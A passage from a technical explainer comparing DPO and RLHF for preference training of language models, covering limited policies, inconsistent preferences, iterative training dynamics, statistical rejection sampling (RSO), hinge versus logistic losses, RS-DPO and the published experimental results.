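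It is less clear that the gains come from the mechanism in the theory. If a model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, the gradients in the constraint will usually be linearly independent, in which case only δ = 0 satisfies it exactly. For large models, AuxDPO replaces the constraint with a penalty on each batch and keeps δ away from zero, so δ does something other than what the theory describes. But AuxDPO had a clear advantage when the experimenters trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as one would expect if it helps with limited models. The experiments don't include RLHF, so they can't show whether AuxDPO gets closer to the RLHF policy.

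### Why RLHF picks a different nearest policy

When a limited policy can't match π*, RLHF also yields an approximation, but it measures distance from π* with the KL divergence in the opposite direction. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* shows why in a simplified case with two responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

With these choices, the gap between the implicit rewards is log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)). The two probabilities add up to 1, so applying σ to the gap gives back π(y₁). In the same way, the true probability that people prefer y₁ is π*(y₁). The DPO loss with unlimited labels is therefore

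−π*(y₁) log π(y₁) − π*(y₂) log π(y₂) = KL( π* ‖ π ) + constant

RLHF minimises the reverse divergence, KL( π ‖ π* ), so the two methods differ only if the policy cannot reach π*.

Suppose the policy has to give the first response the same probability q on two equally common prompts, while π* gives it 0.99 on one prompt and 0.50 on the other. DPO minimises its loss at the average of the two probabilities, 0.745. RLHF averages the log-odds, which gives 0.909. The reverse divergence heavily penalises giving probability to responses that π* almost rules out, so the prompt with 0.99 has more influence in RLHF than in DPO.

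*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* counts early stopping, weight decay and dropout as constraints on the policy, alongside limits from its architecture, because each prevents training from reaching the unrestricted optimum. In a simulation with three responses, the paper adds the same penalty on the policy to DPO and to RLHF with the true reward. The two methods gave almost the same policy without the penalty, but their policies grew considerably further apart as it increased. The paper concludes that DPO's success in practice can't simply be credited to its link with RLHF.

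That conclusion is fair for RLHF with a perfect reward. In practice, the reward model's own limits can cancel or reverse RLHF's advantage.

### Which method wins?

Shi and colleagues analyse the combinations, assuming unlimited labels and exact optimisation. They judge each method by the RLHF objective under the true reward.

| | Reward models include the true reward | Reward models do not |
|---|---|---|
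| Policies include π* | Both reach π* | DPO does at least as well |
| Policies do not include π* | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

The example where RLHF does better has two good responses of equal reward r, a bad response of reward 0 and a uniform reference policy. The policies are the same one-parameter family as before, with the bad response always between the two good ones. Comparisons of the bad response with each good one push θ equally in opposite directions, and people are evenly split between the good responses. DPO therefore stays at the uniform policy whatever the values of r and β, and gives the bad response a third of the time.

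With r = 1 and β = 0.1, RLHF moves away from the uniform policy because moving in either direction makes the bad response rarer. It gives one of the good responses nearly all the probability and the bad one about 1 chance in 22,000. The other good response becomes rarer still, since this family of policies cannot favour both. The objective is about 0.89, against 0.67 for DPO. RLHF has this advantage only when β is below r/3. Above that, the uniform policy is the best available, so RLHF stays there too.

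Rejection sampling would not help DPO in this example. π* gives the two good responses equal probability, so pairs drawn from it push DPO equally in opposite directions and leave it at the uniform policy. Oddly, a dataset that left out one of the good responses would take DPO almost exactly to the RLHF solution. Shi and colleagues also prove that even an elaborate scheme for drawing pairs from the changing policy can fail to close the gap between DPO and RLHF.

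Moving the restriction from the policy to the reward model reverses the result for the same three responses. The reward model must now score the bad response halfway between the two good ones, and its best fit gives all three the same score. RLHF therefore stays at the reference policy, while DPO, with an unrestricted policy, reaches π*.

If the reward models and policies are limited in the same way, so that the possible reward models are exactly the implicit rewards of the possible policies, DPO and RLHF perform equally well because they fit the same rewards to the same comparisons. RLHF did better than DPO in the earlier example because it had the true reward. A reward model with the same single parameter would learn the same reversed rewards from the same data, and RLHF would then also make the best response less likely.

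When the reward model and the policy are limited in different ways, which method does better depends partly on luck. In one construction, the reward model has only one possible setting, which gives two equally good responses very different scores and puts the bad response between them. RLHF with this wrong reward still beats DPO, because it moves away from the uniform policy and DPO doesn't.

Shi and colleagues tested the main cases with GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters. They treated an existing model of harmlessness as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better with a perfect reward and a limited policy. DPO did better with a limited reward model and a full policy, and also when both were limited. The results match the theory, but the experiments used an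 online version of DPO, which generates new responses during training, so they don't directly test DPO on a fixed dataset.

### Can a reward be easier to learn than a policy?

The table above doesn't show which cell developers are usually in. Swamy and colleagues argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the true reward is often simpler than the policy that maximises it, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. If so, a small reward model may be accurate when a policy of the same size isn't.

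Fitting a reward model cannot add information to the labels, and Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO give equally good policies if the reward and policy families match. They argue that fitting a reward model can still help because learning a simple reward first narrows the search. RLHF then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all the policies the network can represent.

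Shi and colleagues explain why the policy's task is harder in language models. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy writes one word at a time, and the right probability for each word depends on everything that might follow it. For any word before the last, the policy must represent β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over continuations sampled from the reference policy. This can turn even a very simple reward into a complicated function of the reference policy.

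They make the argument precise for responses of two words. The reward for the first word depends on d features, of which only k matter. With n labelled pairs, and assuming that the reward for the second word is known, a reward model that may use only k features has an error of at most roughly

k log d / n

To choose the first word, the policy has to look ahead to the second. This makes nearly all the features matter to the first choice, so DPO can't benefit from a reward that depends on only a few. Once n is at least about d², no estimator of the DPO policy can have an error below roughly d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter to the reward, k log d is about 69, compared with d = 1,000, so the reward model's error is roughly 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

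This result is consistent with the equality of DPO and RLHF on the same finite dataset, because that equality requires matching reward and policy families, and here the reward model has a restriction that the policy lacks. The restriction is hard to use, because finding the best k features generally means searching through many combinations. A practical version that penalises large weights instead has a weaker guarantee, with an error of √(k log d / n). With 1,000 features and a million labels, that is about 0.008, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. The theorem therefore shows that a reward can be much easier to learn, but not that an ordinary reward model will benefit.

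The experiments give some support for a practical benefit. Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, starting from the same SFT model. As the number of pairs fell, the separate reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards at identifying both the better response and the safer one.

### Preferences that no reward can explain

If people's preferences violate the Bradley–Terry assumption, even a perfect model cannot recover the true reward, because none exists. Without a true reward, there is also no π* in the sense used so far.

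In the earlier example of inconsistent preferences, people preferred B to A and C to B 73.1% of the time, but C to A only 75% of the time. According to Wills and colleagues, reaching the lowest possible loss requires rewards that match the log-odds of all three preferences, and no such rewards exist here. The first two preferences each have log-odds of 1, so the log-odds of preferring C to A would have to be 2, but they are 1.10. DPO has to spread the discrepancy of 0.90 over the three pairs, and it puts most of it on pairs that people rarely compare.

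With the original reference policy of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and β = 1, an unrestricted policy gives these results:

| Comparisons of A with C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| As common as each other pair | 0.255 | 0.314 | 0.431 |
| Nearly all the data | 0.309 | 0.321 | 0.370 |

People answer each question the same way in all three rows, and only the mix of questions changes. An unrestricted reward model would fit the same compromise, so RLHF with the same pairs and β would return the same three policies.

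*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives a general account of how sampling affects the result, mainly for IPO, whose solution has a simple form. If both responses in each pair come independently from a distribution μ, IPO's optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( w(y)/β )

where w(y) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. A response therefore gains or loses according to the opponents it happens to meet.

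Like IPO, DPO and RLHF rank responses by their average win rate against μ. When the DPO loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted average win rate equals its true one. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of reward for every response, so a higher average win rate always means a higher fitted reward. The order therefore matches IPO's, although the sizes of the gaps between responses differ. If the reference policy is uniform and the policy and reward model are unrestricted, the paper's ranking results apply to all three methods.

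Those results are mostly negative for a fixed μ. A response that beats every other one more than half the time may not have the highest average win rate. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 99% of the time. If μ is uniform, Y has an average win rate of 66% and X only 50.7%, so training favours Y. X has the highest average win rate only if μ produces Z less than about 2% of the time.

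The paper proves that some μ puts such a winner first whenever one exists, using distributions that favour the responses people prefer. This gives Liu and colleagues' proposal more support than the Bradley–Terry case does, since a good policy would rarely produce Z. But it is not a general solution. For some preferences with a consistent ranking from best to worst, changing μ can put the best response in any position except last. For others, no μ that includes every response reproduces the whole ranking.

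Changing the sampling distribution μ does not change the order of the responses if preferences are strongly transitive. This means that, for any three responses, people prefer the best to the worst at least as strongly as they prefer the best to the middle one or the middle one to the worst. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this condition, and so does the A, B and C example, which is why the order never changes in the table above. Changing μ can still change the size of the gaps between responses. Under a further condition on the preferences, the paper shows that sampling highly ranked responses more often makes IPO separate good responses more sharply. With exact Bradley–Terry preferences, μ has no such effect on DPO, because DPO's optimum does not depend on μ.

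### What happens over repeated rounds?

Developers often repeat the process, using the newly trained model to generate the next set of pairs and sometimes as the next reference policy, so a small effect of sampling can build up over the rounds. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* models this with two parameters. A fraction λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source, while α controls how closely the reference policy follows the current one. At α = 0 the reference never changes, and at α = 1 each round uses the previous round's policy as the reference.

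If preferences form a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, the policy may never settle. Suppose that each of three responses beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and the original reference policy and the fixed source are uniform. The uniform policy is then a resting point for IPO, but an unstable one if

α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1

When the uniform policy is unstable, the trained policy keeps circling instead of returning to it. With 80% preferences, a fixed reference and all responses from the current policy, this happens when β is below about 0.17. A theorem guarantees that the policy settles if β is above about 0.26. If the reference always matches the current policy, the uniform policy is unstable for any β, as long as some responses come from the current policy.

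When people rank the responses consistently, the policy can collapse onto a single response. The paper proves that IPO with α = 1 ends up giving the top response all the probability if the preferences satisfy a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity. Keeping α below 1 prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come arbitrarily close to it when λ/(β(1 − α)) is large. The paper reports the same qualitative behaviour for DPO.

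With Bradley–Terry preferences, the collapse of DPO is easy to calculate, and it comes entirely from changing the reference. Each round multiplies the current policy by exp(r*/β), so after T rounds the result is

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( T · r*(y)/β )

This is the optimal policy for a KL penalty of β/T. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, five rounds at β = 1 raise C's probability from 0.2 to 0.990, the same as one round at β = 0.2. If the reference stays fixed, DPO returns to the same π* every round, however much of the data comes from the current policy.

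RLHF drifts in the same way if it goes through the same steps. Whenever the two methods return the same policy from the same data, they draw their next pairs from the same distribution and use the same next reference policy, so they agree in every later round. This holds for cyclic preferences as well as consistent ones, so agreement between DPO and RLHF does not show that either has reached a sensible policy.

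When developers train the reward model only once, the choice of the original pairs still matters, but the effect of resampling does not accumulate. PPO generates new responses during training, but nobody labels them, so they do not change the reward model. If developers label new responses and retrain the reward model on them, the effect can accumulate.

The evidence for these dynamics comes from simulations on small preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. The simulations ran the equations for 3,000 rounds on four responses at a time, and oscillation and collapse became stronger as α or λ/β increased. However, the experimenters chose a quality at random for each pair, which can create cycles even if every person has consistent preferences. Only 118 of the roughly 5,000 tables they kept were cyclic. The simulations also let each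 response's probability vary freely. A language model shares its parameters across responses, so it would also have the problems of a limited policy.

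## How does statistical rejection sampling produce pairs from the estimated optimal policy?

Nobody can draw responses from π* directly, because the true reward is unknown and Z(x) is impractical to compute. Liu and colleagues replace the true reward with an estimate fitted to human comparisons. They then use rejection sampling, which requires only the relative probabilities of the target distribution, so they don't have to calculate Z(x).

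### The pipeline

RSO starts from an SFT model, which also serves as the reference policy, and a set of human comparisons between responses that other models wrote. Liu and colleagues then take six steps:

1. They train a ranking model on the human comparisons.
2. They sample 64 candidate responses to each prompt from the SFT model.
3. They score every candidate with the ranking model.
4. They accept 8 of the 64 by rejection sampling, with β = 0.5.
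5. They group the 8 into 4 pairs, and the ranking model picks the winner of each.
6. They train the policy on these pairs, using the DPO loss or a close relative.

People label nothing after the first step. Every later judgement comes from the ranking model.

The ranking model reads a prompt and two responses together and outputs "A" or "B". The probability it assigns to "A", ρ(x, y₁, y₂), estimates the chance that people prefer the first response. Liu and colleagues argue that this kind of model is easier to train than one that scores a single response. In their main experiments, they used T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) as the ranking model and T5-large (770 million) as the policy. Smaller ranking models did not train reliably.

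Rejection sampling needs a score for each response, not a verdict on each pair. Liu and colleagues therefore pick one random response from the SFT model as a baseline, y_b, give it a score of zero, and work backwards from the Bradley–Terry formula:

r(x, y) = log( ρ(x, y, y_b) / (1 − ρ(x, y, y_b)) )

A candidate with a 73.1% chance of beating the baseline scores 1. If the ranking model's probabilities fit Bradley–Terry exactly, the choice of baseline makes no difference, because it shifts every score for a prompt by the same amount. But a pairwise model need not be that consistent. A ranking model that learned the inconsistent preferences from the earlier example would score C 1 point higher than B if the baseline were B, but only 0.10 points higher if the baseline were A.

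The sampling adds some computation. For each prompt, RSO needs 64 responses from the SFT model and 67 calls to the ranking model (63 for the scores and 4 for the labels), while DPO on existing comparisons needs neither. Liu and colleagues report that this stage still took less than 10% of total training time. They draw the responses for each prompt only once, the ranking model outputs a single word, and the work can run in parallel over the whole dataset.

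### The acceptance rule

Rejection sampling draws from a target distribution by proposing samples from another distribution and throwing some of them away. In RSO, the SFT model makes the proposals and the target is π_r, the policy that would be optimal if the estimated reward were correct. Let M be the largest value that π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) takes for any response. The exact procedure is to propose a response y, draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and accept y if

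u < π_r(y|x) / ( M · π_ref(y|x) )

The chance of proposing y and then accepting it is π_ref(y|x) times the right-hand side, which equals π_r(y|x)/M. Since M is the same for every response, the accepted responses follow π_r exactly. Summing over all responses gives an overall acceptance rate of 1/M.

The formula for the optimal policy turns this into something a developer can compute. It gives

π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

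This ratio is largest for the response with the highest reward, r_max, so M = exp(r_max/β)/Z(x). Dividing the ratio by M cancels Z(x), and the probability of accepting y is

exp( (r(x, y) − r_max) / β )

It depends only on differences between scores, so the baseline's arbitrary score of zero cancels too. The loop in the published Python code applies the same rule, skipping a candidate if u is greater than or equal to this number and accepting it otherwise.

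With the three responses from earlier and β = 1, the rule works as follows.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | Chance of acceptance | Chance of proposal and acceptance | Share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.529 |

The fifth column sums to 0.378, so it takes about 2.6 proposals to get one accepted response. The last column equals π* because the example uses the true rewards.

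### From accepting everything to keeping the best

When β is very large, the exponent is close to zero, so nearly every candidate passes. At β = 100, even A has a 98% chance of passing. RSO then reduces to labelling random responses from the SFT model.

As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring candidate has any real chance of being accepted. The algorithm goes through the candidates in passes, removes the accepted ones after each pass, and recalculates r_max from those that remain. With a tiny β, each pass therefore accepts the best remaining candidate, and eight passes select the top 8 of the 64.

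In most work on RLHF, "rejection sampling" means this limiting case. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open models, describes sampling K responses, keeping the one with the highest reward and fine-tuning on it as in SFT. Lambert calls this method one of the most widely used and least documented in preference training. RSO with a tiny β would also select the highest-reward responses, but it would compare the best eight with each other, whereas Llama 2's developers trained the model to imitate the best one.

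Keeping the best of N responses also differs from sampling from an optimal policy, because it uses only the order of the scores. If a developer draws three responses from π_ref in the example and keeps the best, the result is A 12.5% of the time, B 38.7% and C 48.8%. Compared with the reference policy, this multiplies the odds of B against A by 5.2 and the odds of C against B by 1.9. The two reward gaps are equal, so an optimal policy with any value of β would multiply both odds by the same factor and could not give these proportions.

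Liu and colleagues interpret β as a measure of how far to trust the reward model, where a small β suits an accurate model. In practice they choose β by validation.

A small β also makes exact rejection sampling wasteful. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 reduces the acceptance rate from 0.378 to 0.25. The rate can never fall below 0.2, the probability that the SFT model produces C. For a language model, this floor is negligible because a long response has a minute probability. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that acceptance becomes rare when the target is far from the proposal distribution, and proposes rejection sampling in several steps. In the example, a model that already produced the policy for β = 1 could supply proposals for β = 0.5, and 66% of them would be accepted. This saves work only if developers train a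 model to produce the intermediate policy directly. Otherwise, the two acceptance rates, 0.378 and 0.66, multiply to 0.25.

### Where the practice departs from the theory

Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm generates distinct samples from π_r as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With 64 candidates, the distribution of accepted responses can be far from π_r, which may in turn be far from π*. The calculations below are not from a published source, except where Liu and colleagues are named.

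#### The reward is an estimate

The acceptance rule exponentiates the ranking model's scoring errors. At β = 0.5, overrating a response by 1 point makes it 7.4 times as likely to be accepted, as long as its score stays below the top score. The same ranking model then labels the pairs, so an overrated response is more likely both to enter the dataset and to be labeled the preferred response in its pair.

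#### The pool is small

The exact rule requires the highest reward of any possible response, but the algorithm uses the highest reward among the remaining candidates. This keeps the algorithm from stalling, because it always accepts the best remaining candidate. It also means the algorithm keeps one candidate in eight for any β, even when the exact rule would accept one in a million.

Keeping eight of 64 candidates limits how far the accepted responses can move from the SFT model. A response with probability p appears on average 64p times among the candidates. Even if the algorithm accepted every copy, their average share of the eight accepted responses would be 8p, so no response can become more than eight times as common as it was among the candidates.

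This limit does not matter in the three-response example, where π* makes C only 2.6 times as common, but it matters a great deal when good responses are rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a reward 5 points above all the others. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy would give that response 95.7% of the time, but only about 6% of pools would contain it, and it would make up at most 0.8% of the accepted responses.

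#### Accepted responses leave the pool

RSO removes each response from the candidates once it has accepted it, whereas independent draws from π_r would sometimes repeat a response. Liu and colleagues present this as a gain in efficiency. It probably also helps DPO by avoiding pairs of identical responses. But it means the eight responses are not independent draws. The best candidate is almost always accepted, and weaker ones have a better chance once it has been removed.

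The published code also merges identical candidates, because it stores them in a dictionary keyed by response text. How often the SFT model produced a response then has no effect. In the three-response example, 64 candidates would shrink to one A, one B and one C, and a single pass would accept them in the proportions 9%, 24.5% and 66.5%. These are the optimal policy's proportions for a uniform reference policy, not the actual one. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so the merging matters mainly for short ones.

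#### The proposals do not come from π_ref

Liu and colleagues sample candidates with a temperature of 0.7 and top-k set to 40. For each token (a word or part of a word), the temperature raises the model's probabilities to the power 1/0.7 and rescales them, which favours tokens that were already likely. Top-k then excludes all but the 40 most likely tokens. Both settings improve the typical candidate, but they also change the distribution it is drawn from, and the acceptance rule assumes that this distribution is π_ref itself.

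If A, B and C were single words, a temperature of 0.7 would change the proposal probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.571, 0.275 and 0.154. With β = 1, A, B and C would then make up 23%, 30% and 46% of the accepted responses, compared with 18%, 29% and 53% under π*. In longer responses, the effect accumulates with each word, and a response containing a word outside the top 40 cannot appear.

None of this changes DPO's optimum under the derivation's conditions, but it makes "samples from the optimal policy" a less accurate description of RSO's pairs.

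### Two different penalty weights

The DPO loss also contains β, and in the derivation this must be the same β that defines the optimal policy. Liu and colleagues instead use a separate parameter, γ, in the loss and set it to 0.05, a tenth of the β they use for sampling.

"Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization" justifies this by changing the preference model. The probability that people prefer the first response becomes σ((γ/β)(r₁ − r₂)) instead of σ(r₁ − r₂). With the paper's settings, a response that is better by 1 point would win 52.5% of the time instead of 73.1%. If labels were that noisy, the loss would still lead to the policy for β = 0.5.

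But the scores in the acceptance rule come from the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, and both formulas cannot be right for the same ranking model. If its labels follow the ordinary formula, the loss is lowest when γ times the change in the log-ratio equals the difference in reward. The fitted policy is then

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/γ )

This conclusion follows from Liu and colleagues' equations, although they do not draw it themselves. For each point of reward, the sampling stage multiplies the odds between two responses by 7.4, while the loss has a target factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. In the three-response example, the pairs would come from a policy that gives C 80% of the time, while the target policy in training would give a response other than C about three times in a billion.

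So even an exact sampler would not draw pairs from the policy that the loss is estimating, although that was the reason for using rejection sampling. If the ranking model always labels the response more likely to win as the winner, instead of drawing labels at random, the target is even more extreme, because the DPO loss has no minimum when labels are one-sided. Training stops well before either limit. Liu and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the highest score from the ranking model, so the final policy depends on when they stop as well as on γ.

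### Logistic and hinge losses

Liu and colleagues also use their framework to connect DPO with sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), an earlier method that trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Both treat each pair as a classification problem in which the policy has to identify the winner. With h as before for the change in the log-ratio of winner to loser, the two losses are

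logistic: log( 1 + exp(−γh) )

hinge: max( 0, 1 − γh )

The logistic loss with γ = β is the DPO loss, so DPO is a logistic regression. It has no constant term because two responses with equal rewards should each win half the time. The hinge loss comes from the support vector machine, a classifier trained to put every example on the correct side of a boundary by at least a fixed margin. Examples already beyond that margin add nothing to the loss.

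SLiC is close to a support vector machine of this kind, but its original loss uses the winner's and loser's probabilities under the trained policy without dividing them by those of the reference policy. To prevent drift, it adds a term that rewards the policy for reproducing a reference answer. Liu and colleagues found that this term made little difference and dropped it. They propose the hinge loss above, which divides by the reference probabilities, as an improvement. A loss with neither the division nor the extra term would not tie the policy to the SFT model.

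*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places the logistic and hinge losses in a family that also includes IPO, and compares them on data in which the winners can be separated perfectly from the losers. On such data the hinge loss stops decreasing at the margin, so it offers some protection against the overfitting that single labels cause under the logistic loss. With γ = 0.05 the protection is slight, because the margin is at h = 20, where the odds have already changed by a factor of 485 million.

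The drawback of the hinge loss is that it does not measure how strongly people prefer a response. For a single pair with unlimited labels, the logistic loss is lowest at γh = 0.41 if the better response wins 60% of the time, and at γh = 2.94 if it wins 95% of the time. The hinge loss is lowest at γh = 1 in both cases, so minimising it does not generally lead to π*, even under ideal conditions and with pairs drawn from π* itself. Tang and colleagues prove a weaker equivalence: for any loss in the family, the policy that minimises it is the optimal policy for a reward model trained with the same loss. The hinge version of DPO thus matches RLHF with a hinge-trained reward model, which is not the one developers normally use.

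The losses also differ in how they hold the policy near the reference at the start of training. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* reproduces an approximation for small h that splits each loss into a term that pushes h up and a term that restrains it, which is proportional to the average of h². The hinge loss is a straight line near h = 0, so its restraining term is zero. The logistic loss has a restraining term, but that term averages over the pairs in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's own responses. Tang and colleagues warn that the restraining term and the KL penalty are generally different. They should be closer when the pairs resemble the trained policy's responses, which is a better argument for RSO's sampling than the maximum likelihood argument.

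### Rejecting pairs instead of responses

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) lists RSO alongside RS-DPO as variants of rejection sampling, but RS-DPO does not sample from an optimal policy. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, draw 16 responses to each prompt from the SFT model and score each one with an ordinary reward model. They then consider all 120 possible pairs and keep those in which

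σ( (r₁ − r₂)/τ ) > η

where r₁ is the higher score, η is a threshold and τ is a temperature. No random number is involved. With η = 0.85 and τ = 1, a pair survives if its responses differ by more than 1.73 points, and the higher-scoring one is the winner. The policy then trains on the surviving pairs with the ordinary DPO loss and β = 0.1.

The settings η and τ act as a single setting, because together they only fix the smallest acceptable gap. For example, η = 0.80 with τ = 1 and η = 0.85 with τ = 0.8 both imply a gap of 1.39. Khaki and colleagues got nearly the same number of pairs from each combination, 63,938 and 63,796 from 10,300 prompts, or about 5% of all possible pairs.

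RSO with a small β tends to compare good responses with other good ones, while RS-DPO is designed to compare good responses with bad ones. RS-DPO's labels also overstate the reward model's confidence. At a threshold of 0.85, the lower-scoring response should win up to 15% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, but it never wins in the dataset, so the DPO loss again has no finite minimum.

Khaki and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using 300 questions from AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO on the original dataset's pairs had a win rate of 65.3%, and RS-DPO with a threshold of 0.85 had 74.2%. Pairing the best of the 16 responses with the worst gave 72.5%, which is indistinguishable from RS-DPO given standard errors of about 2.5 points. Chance would not easily explain the improvement over the original pairs, which came without any attempt to approximate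 π*. But the new pairs came from a different source and also had a different labeller, a reward model that had been trained on several other datasets as well as the original one. When they repeated the comparison on another dataset, with a reward model trained only on that dataset's labels, pairing best with worst gave 69.2% and the original pairs gave 65.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

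## What did the rejection-sampling experiments show?

Liu and colleagues tested RSO on two tasks. One was summarising Reddit posts, using the TL;DR dataset and its 93,000 human comparisons. The other was giving helpful answers in conversation, using the helpfulness part of a set of about 161,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had published. For each task they trained a policy with 770 million parameters on pairs from three sources:

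- Human pairs are the comparisons already in the dataset. Other models wrote the responses and people chose the winners. Training on these pairs with the logistic loss is ordinary DPO.
- For SFT pairs, the SFT model writes eight responses to each prompt, and the 11-billion-parameter ranking model picks the winner in each of four pairs.
- RSO pairs differ from SFT pairs only in that rejection sampling selects the eight responses from 64 candidates.

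They combined each source with the logistic loss, SLiC's original hinge loss, and the hinge loss that divides by the reference probabilities.

Three automatic judges compared each policy's responses with the reference answers in the SFT data. The first was the ranking model. The second was a "gold" reward model, built on a different base model but trained on the same human comparisons. The third was PaLM 2-L, a large Google model that was given a few worked examples and judged each comparison eight times, four of them with the order reversed. People also rated some of the responses. PaLM 2-L is the most useful of the automatic judges, because a policy can learn to exploit the ranking model's mistakes, and the gold model may share them.

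The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won according to PaLM 2-L.

| Task, policy size and loss | Human pairs | SFT pairs | RSO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 770M, logistic | 67.72 | 69.02 | 71.86 |
| TL;DR, 770M, hinge without reference | 60.54 | 67.34 | 69.26 |
| TL;DR, 770M, hinge with reference | 66.63 | 68.46 | 70.84 |
| TL;DR, 11B, logistic | 85.03 | 85.66 | 86.01 |
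| Helpfulness, 770M, logistic | 24.01 | 39.56 | 40.98 |
| Helpfulness, 770M, hinge without reference | 15.69 | 30.66 | 32.56 |
| Helpfulness, 770M, hinge with reference | 22.89 | 35.96 | 38.58 |
| Helpfulness, 11B, logistic | 52.80 | 66.79 | 70.26 |

RSO pairs gave the best result in every row. For the 11B policy, Liu and colleagues report relative improvements over DPO of 1.1% on TL;DR and 33.1% on helpfulness, which are gains of 1.0 and 17.5 percentage points.

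### How much of the gain comes from rejection sampling?

Most of the improvement on helpfulness comes from replacing human pairs with SFT pairs, before any rejection sampling. With the logistic loss, this step accounts for 15.6 of the 17.0 points gained by the 770M policy and 14.0 of the 17.5 gained by the 11B policy.

The step changes several things at once. The policy's own starting model now writes the responses, and the ranking model labels them instead of people. The TL;DR prompts also change, because they come from the separate SFT dataset. The helpfulness prompts are probably the same, since the SFT data for that task consist of the preferred responses from the human comparisons. The number of pairs also grows. TL;DR has four pairs for each of its 117,000 prompts, or 468,000 in total, which is five times as many as people labelled.

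The experiments narrow down these causes but do not separate them. The gains do not seem to depend on learning from a larger model. The 770M policy's labels came from a model 14 times its size, but the 11B policy was as large as the ranking model and still gained 14 points on helpfulness. The ranking model's judgements do not fully explain the gains by themselves. Under RAFT, which trains the policy to imitate the SFT model's highest-scoring response, the 770M policy won 53.8% of comparisons on TL;DR and 25.0% on helpfulness. Both figures are about 15 points below those for SFT pairs with the logistic loss, so learning from the losing responses evidently helps.

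To find out whether the responses or the labels matter more, one could have the ranking model relabel the responses in the human dataset and train on those pairs. Liu and colleagues did not try this.

Only the comparison between SFT pairs and RSO pairs isolates the effect of rejection sampling, because the prompts, the labeller and the number of pairs stay the same. With the logistic loss, switching from SFT pairs to RSO pairs added 2.8 points on TL;DR and 1.4 on helpfulness for the 770M policy, and 0.4 on TL;DR and 3.5 on helpfulness for the 11B policy.

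Gains this small could partly be noise. If PaLM 2-L judged all 6,000 validation examples for TL;DR, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The policy trained on SFT pairs also won 69.02% in the main comparison but 68.51% in a later one. Its score from the ranking model was 88.63% both times, which suggests that PaLM 2-L's verdicts vary by about half a point from run to run. The 0.4-point gain for the 11B policy on TL;DR is therefore too small to be evidence of an improvement.

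The consistency of the results is more persuasive. A further experiment tested whether the method transfers to summarising news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, without any human comparisons or reference summaries for that task. A ranking model trained on Reddit summaries labelled the responses to the news prompts. RSO pairs beat SFT pairs by 1.1, 2.3 and 1.6 points with the three losses. Together with the eight rows of the table, that makes 11 comparisons, all in favour of rejection sampling, with an average gain of 2.0 points. Many of these comparisons share a dataset and a ranking model, so they are not independent, but rejection sampling probably did help a little.

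### Does it help because the pairs resemble samples from π*?

Rejection sampling brings the pairs closer to the estimated optimal policy, but it also improves the responses being compared. Liu and colleagues' ablations on TL;DR, which changed one setting at a time, provide some evidence about which of these effects matters.

They varied the sampling parameter β with the loss parameter γ fixed at 0.05, and then varied γ with β fixed at 0.5:

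| Parameter | Values tried | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0, 0.05, 0.5, 5 | 0.5 |
| γ | 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.05 |

The best β was between 0, which keeps the eight candidates the ranking model ranks highest, and 5, which keeps eight almost at random. This is surprising because the same ranking model was used to evaluate the results, which should have favoured β = 0. Perhaps the top eight candidates were too similar for comparisons between them to be informative.

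If rejection sampling helped because it draws pairs from the policy that the loss estimates, results should be best when β and γ are equal. Two combinations set them equal, at 0.5 and at 0.05, and both did worse than β = 0.5 with γ = 0.05. The test at 0.05 is weak because 64 candidates are far too few to approximate such an extreme target. The test at 0.5 is fairer and counts against the maximum likelihood explanation, but one ablation on one dataset isn't conclusive.

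Another ablation tested training the policy on all 64 candidates. A single round puts each response in one pair, while a tournament keeps pairing the winners until one remains, and the policy trains on every pair. The table shows win rates as judged by PaLM 2-L.

| Responses to each prompt | Single round | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| 8 from the SFT model | 68.51 | 68.57 |
| 64 from the SFT model | 68.84 | 71.08 |
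| 8 chosen by rejection sampling | 71.86 | 71.69 |

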